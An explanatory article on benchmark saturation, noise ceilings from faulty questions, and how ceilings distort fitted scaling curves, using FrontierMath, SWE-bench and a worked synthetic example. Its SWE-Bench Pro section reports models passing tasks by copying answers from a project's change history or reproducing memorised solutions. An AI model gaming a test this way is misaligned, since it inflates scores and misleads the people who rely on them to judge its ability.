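# Benchmark saturation and its effect on measured scaling relationships

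## Benchmarks, training compute and the curves drawn between them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years are comparable. As models improve, the best ones eventually get almost everything right. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning researchers can no longer use its scores to tell the strongest models apart.

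Benchmark saturation matters mainly because people use benchmark scores to fit scaling relationships as well as to rank models. These relationships are curves that link a resource, usually training compute, to performance, and people extend them to models not yet built. Some developers have safety rules that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. Both the curves and the raw scores inform judgements about when that will happen, and saturation makes both less reliable.

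### How a benchmark score comes about

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. One example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing, however good the reasoning. Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as research-level mathematics. Two are public samples and Epoch AI normally tests on the other 41, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points.

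Every benchmark score has a floor, the score expected from guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options the floor is 25%, so a model that scores 27% has done barely better than chance. FrontierMath's floor is close to zero because its answers are often integers or algebraic expressions rather than choices from a list. The ceiling, the highest score a model can reach, is nominally 100%, but errors in the answer key can lower it.

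Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, accuracy is best read as an estimate of a model's chance of success under particular conditions. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on an earlier version of FrontierMath Tier 4 with 48 private problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the amount of text a model could read and write per problem tenfold because newer models kept hitting the limit, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A change like that can raise a model's score without further training.

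### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate for ordinary language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers increase compute by multiples, so charts usually show it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, such as ten.

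In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Pretraining loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow, measured on text not used in training. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and raising that probability to 90% would lower the loss to 0.11. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

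The later stages are called post-training. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss describes the raw pretrained model and does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Two models with the same loss can therefore get quite different benchmark scores.

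Loss falls with training compute in a remarkably regular way. The usual form is

L = L₀ + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from data. The second term is a power law: multiply compute by a given factor and the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same fraction every time. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take the exponent from a well-known 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues and calculate that halving the removable loss requires roughly 90 times the compute. On two logarithmic axes this is a straight line, so developers can train a series of small models, fit the line and read off what a much larger one should achieve.

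### Why accuracy bends

Accuracy cannot follow a power law in compute for long. If a model scores 5% and its score doubles each time compute grows by a fixed factor, it reaches 80% after four doublings, and the next would take it to 160%. Loss also has a limit, but it approaches that limit from above, so its distance from the limit can keep halving without ever reaching zero.

Fogelson and colleagues, building on earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues, give a short derivation of the shape that accuracy takes instead. Take a question whose answer is T tokens long, and suppose that every token must be right. If L now stands for the removable loss alone, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L). If the tokens are independent of one another, the chance of getting all of them right is that number multiplied by itself T times:

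Accuracy = e^(−L·T) = e^(−A·T·C^(−α))

If a model starts at 5% accuracy and its training compute is multiplied by 90 six times, its accuracy rises to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83%, 91% and 95%. Each step halves both the loss and the exponent, but the second step adds 25 points while the sixth adds only four. Longer answers shift the whole curve towards more compute without changing its shape.

A curve that starts at a floor, rises and levels off at a ceiling is called a sigmoid. The derivation is a sketch, since a real model can notice and correct a mistake, and the formula is based only on pretraining. The general shape has better support than the particular formula. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen that fitted sigmoids to scores on two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, as a function of compute.

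Researchers often straighten the curve by plotting the log-odds of success, which are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Accuracy | Wrong answers in 400 | Log-odds (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 0 |
| 88% | 48 | 2 |
| 98% | 8 | 4 |
| 99.75% | 1 | 6 |

The log-odds rise by two from each row to the next, while the gain in accuracy shrinks from 38 points to 10 and then to less than two. If accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute follows a logistic curve, the most common sigmoid, then log-odds plotted the same way follow a straight line. Log-odds also have no upper limit and keep rising as the error rate falls toward zero. A perfect score has no finite log-odds, because calculating the odds would mean dividing by a zero chance of failure.

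The table also shows how a ceiling can hide large differences in compute. Models scoring 98% and 99.75% would nearly overlap on an ordinary accuracy chart, but the second makes an eighth as many errors, which is three halvings. Near the ceiling, the error rate is almost proportional to the removable loss, so by the estimate of Fogelson and colleagues each halving takes 90 times as much compute, and three take about 730,000 times as much.

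### Who uses the curves

Developers use these curves to decide what to train. Large training runs are slow and expensive, so developers want some idea of the result before paying for one. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast because they also depend on everything that comes after pretraining, but they are closer to what customers will notice.

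Forecasters and economists ask broader questions, such as how long the best models will keep their lead over cheap ones. A benchmark's ceiling can determine the answer regardless of the data. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a leading developer whose training budget grows exponentially and a poorer one whose budget stays fixed, though both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that on any bounded measure that never falls as compute grows, the gap must eventually close, because the leader nears the upper bound first and then has little room to improve. On log-odds, or any measure that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the gap never closes. Depending on the measure, the same pair of models would therefore support opposite policies, one suited to abilities that will soon be everywhere and the other to abilities that a few rich companies will hold.

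Outsiders seldom know how much compute was used to train a model, so many of their charts use release date instead. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots loss against release date for 13 OpenAI models, using figures the company published. All were measured on the same unseen text from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A chart by date can show such a change of pace if the measure has not saturated, but it cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

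Safety teams need the curves to act in time. If a company must strengthen its protections before a model can, for example, carry out serious cyberattacks, it helps to know a year ahead that such a model is coming. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to tie the pace of development to such measurements. Each company would set limits based partly on loss, and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone.

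### FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath shows how quickly a hard benchmark can saturate. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes its history. Epoch AI released the first version in November 2024, when older mathematics tests had stopped separating the leading models. Those models solved fewer than 2% of FrontierMath's problems. Within a year Epoch AI needed harder problems, and it added Tier 4 on 11 July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, typically by condensing a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

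The best score at launch was about 5%, according to 量子位. A few days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, with most leading models at zero. On 48 problems, these figures differ by less than one right answer. Epoch AI then reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, the last in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for its new model in the results table of *GPT-6 Astra*, equivalent to 40 right answers out of 41. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 83.0%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The best score had risen from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months.

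The gain from 38% to 83.0% is 45 points, and the last stretch, from 83.0% to 97.6%, adds less than 15, but each is an increase of about 2.1 in log-odds.

The early and late scores come from different versions of the test, so comparing them requires some caution. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more, after a review found far more errors than expected. No model could have scored 97.6% on the original version. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. However, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems Epoch AI had held back, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of those OpenAI had access to. The quality of the solutions seems to have improved along with the score. By launch, models had collectively solved three problems, using correct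 assumptions that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, found GPT-6 Astra's solution quite close to the intended one.

Training compute alone cannot explain a rise this steep. By the formula above, going from 5% to 95% would require multiplying compute by 90 six times, a factor of about 500 billion, and no developer came close to that in fourteen months. Most of the gain must have come from other sources, including better training methods, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning on each problem. A plot of Tier 4 scores against date combines all of these effects, so it is not a scaling relationship in the strict sense.

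Forecasters did not expect such fast progress either. In an undated snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market on the best result by the end of 2026, traders considered 60–70% the most likely range and put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%.

Epoch AI has since moved on to problems that no human has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a proof or disproof that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other models they tested scored zero. Those four may differ considerably in mathematical ability, but differences in ability are not measurable when models all get the minimum or maximum score.

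## How saturation is defined and where the real ceiling lies

A benchmark is saturated when models' scores crowd together near the highest achievable score. The definition has to include this ceiling because scores can also crowd together when models get almost every answer wrong. Crowding is fairly easy to measure, but the ceiling is harder to find because many benchmarks contain faulty questions on which even a correct answer earns no credit.

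### Saturation, stagnation and human performance

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are too close to tell apart but still well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated.

The distinction matters because stagnation can end without any change to the benchmark. Once a benchmark is saturated, scores have no room left to rise, so better models will not make it useful again. Stagnation may occur because the models share a weakness that a new training method later removes. In their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a case where scores bunched together until a technical advance spread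 them out again. Stagnation can also come from the benchmark itself, for instance if it has too few questions or too much random variation between runs.

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation without reference to human performance, whereas other writers have called a benchmark saturated once models match people. Human scores are often missing, and researchers measure them inconsistently. A benchmark can also still rank models after they reach the human level, as when people average 70% and the two best models score 80% and 95%. If a benchmark's questions are sound and cover the intended skill, saturation means that models can do the task, so it is not a defect in itself.

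### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard with the gap that chance alone might produce.

The calculation starts from the standard error, the typical amount by which a score would change if the benchmark had drawn a different set of equally hard questions. For a score s on n questions, the textbook formula is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective" test size, which by default is the square root of n:

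SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^0.5

The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores, s₁ for the first model and s₅ for the fifth:

SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalized spread R, and the index follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

Index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values of 0.9 or more very high.

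If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 93%, the gap is eight questions. The effective test size is 20, so the standard errors of the two scores are 4.9 and 5.7 percentage points, and the standard error of the gap is 7.5 points. R is then 2/7.5, or 0.27, and the index is about 0.93, which is very high saturation. With the same models and answers but the full 400 questions in the formula, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points, R is 1.19 and the index is about 0.24, which counts as low saturation.

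So whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends heavily on the square root. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest benchmarks would have almost no standard error and would hardly ever count as saturated. There is a case for a larger error than the textbook formula gives, because the formula ignores variation between leaderboards' set-ups. For example, leaderboards differ in the instructions they give to an AI model that grades the answers. But there is no particular reason why this extra variation should make 10,000 questions count as only 100.

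The paper works through five benchmarks as examples. The last column below repeats the calculation with the full test size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
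| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from high saturation to almost none.

The labels are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own significance test. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically alike when R is at most 1.96, the usual 95% standard, but the index at that point is only 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many fields, has an R of 1.23, so its first- and fifth-ranked models are statistically alike. Yet the paper describes it as keeping strong discriminative power. That description would be right if R were calculated with the full test size, which would raise it to nearly 9.

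The formula also makes models look closer than they are because it treats the two scores as independent, although the models answer the same questions. In the example with 400 questions, suppose the fifth model misses the same 20 questions as the best model and eight more. The best model is then right on all eight questions where the two differ, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. If instead their mistakes never overlap, the best model is right on 28 of the 48 questions where they differ, which could easily be luck. Leaderboards that publish only total scores don't show which case applies.

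### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those with clear scoring rules, usable leaderboards and appearances in at least five reports. They added others from widely cited papers, and some to fill gaps such as a shortage of multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, size, language and who wrote the questions.

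Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. These counts depend heavily on how the index is calculated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full test size, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, and when they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48% did. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing two benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

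Several popular safeguards against saturation made no visible difference. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed choices. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference either, and the conference slides call it a myth that private test sets prevent saturation. The evidence for this is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time, given that 29 of the 60 were saturated overall. The study therefore could not have detected a protective effect of ordinary size, and its result is not a good reason to publish test questions.

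Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend with age is not statistically significant. The paper's claim that saturation grows with age relies on a regression that considers many properties at once, in which age is one of the two most consistent predictors. The claim is plausible, since developers have had longer to train towards old benchmarks and old questions have had longer to leak into training data. But 60 benchmarks is a small sample for a regression with at least nine explanatory properties.

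The other consistent predictor is test size, and larger benchmarks have lower saturation. Part of this result comes from the formula. If the example benchmark had 10,000 questions instead of 400, with the same scores of 95% and 93%, its index would drop from 0.93 to 0.70. The correlation therefore adds little to what the formula already implies, but the advice Akhtar and colleagues draw from it, to write more questions, is still good because more questions make small differences easier to detect.

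A more basic limitation is that the index has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score observed so far as a stand-in, so the best model is always at the ceiling and the second half of their definition is always true. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test, has the highest index in the table even though its top scores are only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to stagnation. The index can be high even when scores are near zero. On the 68 open Erdős conjectures described above, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored zero, which gives an index of 0.78, or high saturation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated, and identifying them requires an independent estimate of the ceiling.

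### Faulty questions and the noise ceiling

Models that score 79% on a benchmark like LiveBench could have 21 points left to gain or almost none, depending on how many of the questions are sound. A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong or the grading program fails to recognise an unexpected form of the answer. Some questions are also so ambiguous that giving the expected answer is a matter of luck. These faults create a noise ceiling, a highest achievable score below 100%.

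A simple formula shows the effect. Let b be the share of faulty questions, a the model's success rate on sound questions and g its success rate on faulty ones:

Score = (1 − b) · a + b · g

If no model can score points on the faulty questions, g is zero and a perfect model scores 1 − b. With 20% faulty questions (b = 0.2), the ceiling is 80%. The faulty questions also shrink the differences between models below the ceiling. Two models that are ten points apart on the sound questions are only eight points apart on the whole benchmark. Anyone who assumes a ceiling of 100% will also misread a curve fitted to these scores.

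The problem is older than language models. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark in computer vision, and two teams have since relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the results. One team judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong and the other 15.7%, which would put the ceiling at roughly 89% or 84%. The teams agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images, so experts with plenty of time can still disagree about where the ceiling is. Guo also cites a 2021 audit of ten test sets by Northcutt and colleagues, which showed that label errors can change the ranking of models.

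Errors of this kind spread from one benchmark to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method that estimates model ability and question difficulty together to flag suspicious questions, which researchers then inspected by hand. They found mistakes from two widely used tests, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, in later benchmarks that had reused the material, sometimes in many variants. Benchmarks that share a source can therefore show the same plateau without being independent evidence of it.

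### How auditors estimate the ceiling

The cleanest way to estimate a noise ceiling is to check a random sample of questions. If experts check 100 random questions and find 30 faulty, the ceiling is about 70%, with a sampling error of about nine points either way. Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by dividing the benchmark into easy and doubtful parts and sampling each. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, gives a small example. Two automatic labellers agreed on 62.3% of the test clips and disagreed on the rest. A listener checked 197 clips and found the labels 99.3% accurate where the labellers agreed and 93.5% accurate where they did not. Weighting the two figures by the size of each part gives a ceiling of 97.1%. This figure is rough, and the listener turned out to be wrong about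 three of the clips.

Checking questions is slow and expensive, so auditors often look only at the questions that models fail. This finds faults quickly but gives a badly skewed sample, because a wrong label makes every good model fail, and wrong labels are therefore concentrated among the questions that all models fail. Guo measured the skew on ImageNet, where the true error rate is known. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the whole set, 28% of the images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Each time the group of missed images shrank by half, its share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

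This affects harder benchmarks because, as Guo points out, people often replace a saturated benchmark with a collection of the questions that today's models fail. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and 32% of the images that Guo could check against the relabelling had no correct label among the accepted answers. Part of the benchmark's apparent room for improvement therefore does not exist. Careful selection by people can prevent this. ImageNet-A also kept images that a model had misclassified, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects, and its label error rate was about 10%, no worse than ImageNet's.

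An audit of failures can still put an upper limit on the ceiling if the auditor divides the number of faults by the size of the whole benchmark. The true ceiling may be lower, since questions outside the audit may be faulty too.

Early estimates of a benchmark's ceiling can be far too high. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous, which implies a ceiling of 93% (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid. The June correction addressed errors in 42% of problems across all four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Some of those errors may not have blocked a correct answer, so the old ceiling may have been above 58%, but it was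 clearly well below 93%.

### Low scores near a low ceiling

A noise ceiling can make a benchmark look much harder than it is. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine apparent mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 of 308 cases to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading program, and only 19 to mistakes in the model's physics. In one grading error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6·P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the program compared their written form and gave no credit.

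The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam shows how faulty questions lower a benchmark's ceiling. Physicists judged 86 of 202 questions faulty, which put the ceiling at 57% at most. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 47.3% on the full set, only ten points below that ceiling, so the benchmark was closer to saturation than it appeared. On the remaining 116 questions, the same model scored 78.7%.

This comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The physicists examined only questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt in an earlier run. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise its average from 47% to about 82% even if the questions were sound, so the gain is meaningful only if the physicists were right that they were faulty. Faulty questions stayed in if the model's answer happened to match a wrong answer key. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores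 come from different sets of questions, but reply that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose failures played no part in the selection, also rose from 47.0% to 75.7%.

CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, does not have this weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on its 70 research-level problems was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues had experts work out their own answers to 56 of the problems and graded the model against those. The model scored 82.6% before they revised any questions. The subset may have been easier than the full set, but that could hardly explain a 50-point gap, and the paper concludes that most of it came from the grading.

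### SWE-bench Verified

Two audits by OpenAI concern programming benchmarks that most large developers used to report. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the older benchmark. In each of its 500 tasks, a model gets a real problem report from an open-source Python project and has to change the code so that it passes every hidden test. OpenAI had already tried to remove bad tasks in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed tasks.

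Its staff picked the 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which did not appear in the problem report, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report had not asked for. The remaining faulty tasks had miscellaneous problems.

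The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. If it applied to the whole benchmark, the ceiling would be 41%, about half of what models were already scoring. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, so the ceiling is about 84% if no model can pass them. The best model scored 80.9%, less than three points below that ceiling.

OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible, worth about six points on the full benchmark. One of them required a parameter called edit_only that was not in the problem report. The model's written reasoning included the release in which the software project had added this parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks over up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details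 of the problem text for some tasks, so parts of the benchmark had evidently been in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and scores above the ceiling

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had started checking the tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249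 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, which suggests a ceiling of roughly 70%.

The best score was already ten points above that. Even if the top model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count.

Part of the explanation is that "broken" covers two opposite faults. Some tests reject correct solutions, which lowers the ceiling. Others check so little that incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores without lowering the ceiling. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If those tasks are not counted as broken, the ceiling is 75% to 77%, which is still below the best score but much closer to it.

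Independent checks gave similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, describes an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was weak tests. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but the tests supplied one every time. Another example had the opposite fault. Its tests had been copied from a buggy version of the software, so a correct solution would fail them. A reader later audited the whole benchmark and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%. If the ceiling is 85%, a score of 80.3% is possible without any irregularity.

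A model that scores above a well-estimated ceiling is earning points on questions that a correct answer alone would not pass. On a test with fixed labels, as *TamilEOT* notes, this would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. A model can pick up such errors from training data that the same people or programs labelled. On a programming test, the model may have memorized the original solution, as GPT-5.2 apparently had, or it may find the solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the answer from the project's record of past changes. It also describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model could pass by reproducing the original code but not by following the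 instructions.

Above the ceiling, a higher score can indicate worse behaviour, and replacing the benchmark can change the ranking of models. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a different test in its index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, but between 64 and 84 on the other tests.

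## What a ceiling does to a fitted curve

A ceiling distorts curves as well as rankings. The easiest way to see how is to invent a benchmark and decide in advance how fast ability grows. Any surprise in the scores must then come from the benchmark or from the analysis. Suppose that a model's accuracy depends only on its training compute C, and that

log-odds = 2(x − 23), where x = log₁₀ C

The benchmark has 200 questions, guessing earns nothing, and we assume for now that all the questions are sound. Each tenfold increase in compute adds two to the log-odds of a correct answer, however strong the model already is. Accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The log-odds are zero at 10²³ operations, so a model trained with that much compute gets half the questions right.

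| Training compute (FLOP) | Log-odds | Accuracy | Expected wrong answers in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | −2 | 12% | 176 |
| 10²³ | 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 88% | 24 |
| 10²⁵ | 4 | 98.2% | 3.6 |
| 10²⁶ | 6 | 99.75% | 0.5 |

Ability here means log-odds, which we assume grow at a constant rate. Log-odds may be the wrong unit for a real skill, but that doesn't matter for showing what the ceiling does.

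### False slowdowns

The first three scores lie exactly on a straight line that climbs 38 points for each tenfold increase in compute. An analyst who had only those three models would see no sign of a problem. But at 10²⁵ FLOP, the line predicts a score of 126%.

A second analyst with only the last three models would fit a line that climbs 5.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, a slope about 6.5 times lower than the first analyst's. Anyone comparing the two results would conclude that the returns to compute had collapsed at around 10²⁴ FLOP, although nothing changed at that point.

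The slope of the true curve is 2p(1 − p) per tenfold increase in compute, where p is accuracy. It is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks towards zero at both ends, so the curve rises at a rate of 50 points per tenfold increase at its midpoint, 21 at 88% and only 3.5 at 98.2%. The curve also flattens near the floor, where models with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP would score 0.25% and 1.8%. From 10²⁰ upwards, successive tenfold increases therefore add 1.6, 10, 38, 38, 10 and 1.6 points, which would look like a long standstill, a sudden jump and then a plateau to someone who followed only the scores.

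A single line through all five models does no better. It climbs 22 points per tenfold increase in compute and reaches 114% at 10²⁶ FLOP. It lies above the scores at both ends and below them in the middle. Errors that follow a pattern like this, instead of scattering at random, usually mean the analyst fitted the wrong shape of curve.

The gap between rich and poor developers closes here too, as described earlier. A developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute trails by 38 points when the leader has 10²⁴ FLOP but by only 1.6 points at 10²⁶, although the log-odds of its score are always two lower. Fogelson and colleagues draw the same contrast with data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. A hypothetical developer with a smaller budget falls further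 and further behind in time horizon, but the gap in the chance of completing a task of fixed length eventually closes, and it closes soonest for the shortest tasks.

### Precision near the ceiling

An analyst who knows about the sigmoid can convert the scores to log-odds and fit a straight line. In the example, this works perfectly if the scores are exact. But real scores come from a limited number of questions, and near the ceiling there are soon too few to estimate the log-odds accurately.

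With 200 questions, the textbook standard error of a score is 3.5 points at 50% and 0.9 points at 98.2%, so scores near the ceiling look more precise. But the curve flattens faster than the error shrinks. A small change in accuracy changes the log-odds by that amount divided by p(1 − p), so with n questions the standard error in log-odds is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ (p(1 − p)) = 1/√(n · p(1 − p))

Dividing this by the line's slope, two, gives the standard error in x. Raising 10 to that power gives the factor by which the implied compute is uncertain.

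| Accuracy | Standard error in log-odds | Uncertainty in implied compute | Questions needed for a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | factor of 1.2 | 200 |
| 88% | 0.22 | factor of 1.3 | 480 |
| 98.2% | 0.53 | factor of 1.8 | 2,800 |
| 99.75% | formula fails | no usable estimate | 20,000 |

These factors cover one standard error. Over the usual 95% range, the compute implied by a score of 98.2% could be about 3.3 times too high or too low. Near the ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute requires roughly seven times as many questions to keep the same precision, so adding questions only delays the loss of precision.

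At 99.75% the formula fails because it requires at least a handful of wrong answers, and the model averages half of one. The model has a 61% chance of a perfect score, which has no finite log-odds. It has a 30% chance of exactly one mistake, which would imply 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two mistakes would imply 2 × 10²⁵. No possible score implies the correct figure of 10²⁶ FLOP. A perfect score still shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1.5%, which on this curve means at least 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it sets no upper limit.

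A tenfold difference in compute can disappear in this way. The models with 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are expected to differ by three questions, or about 1.5 standard errors of the gap, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The models with 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, also ten times apart in compute, differ by nine standard errors.

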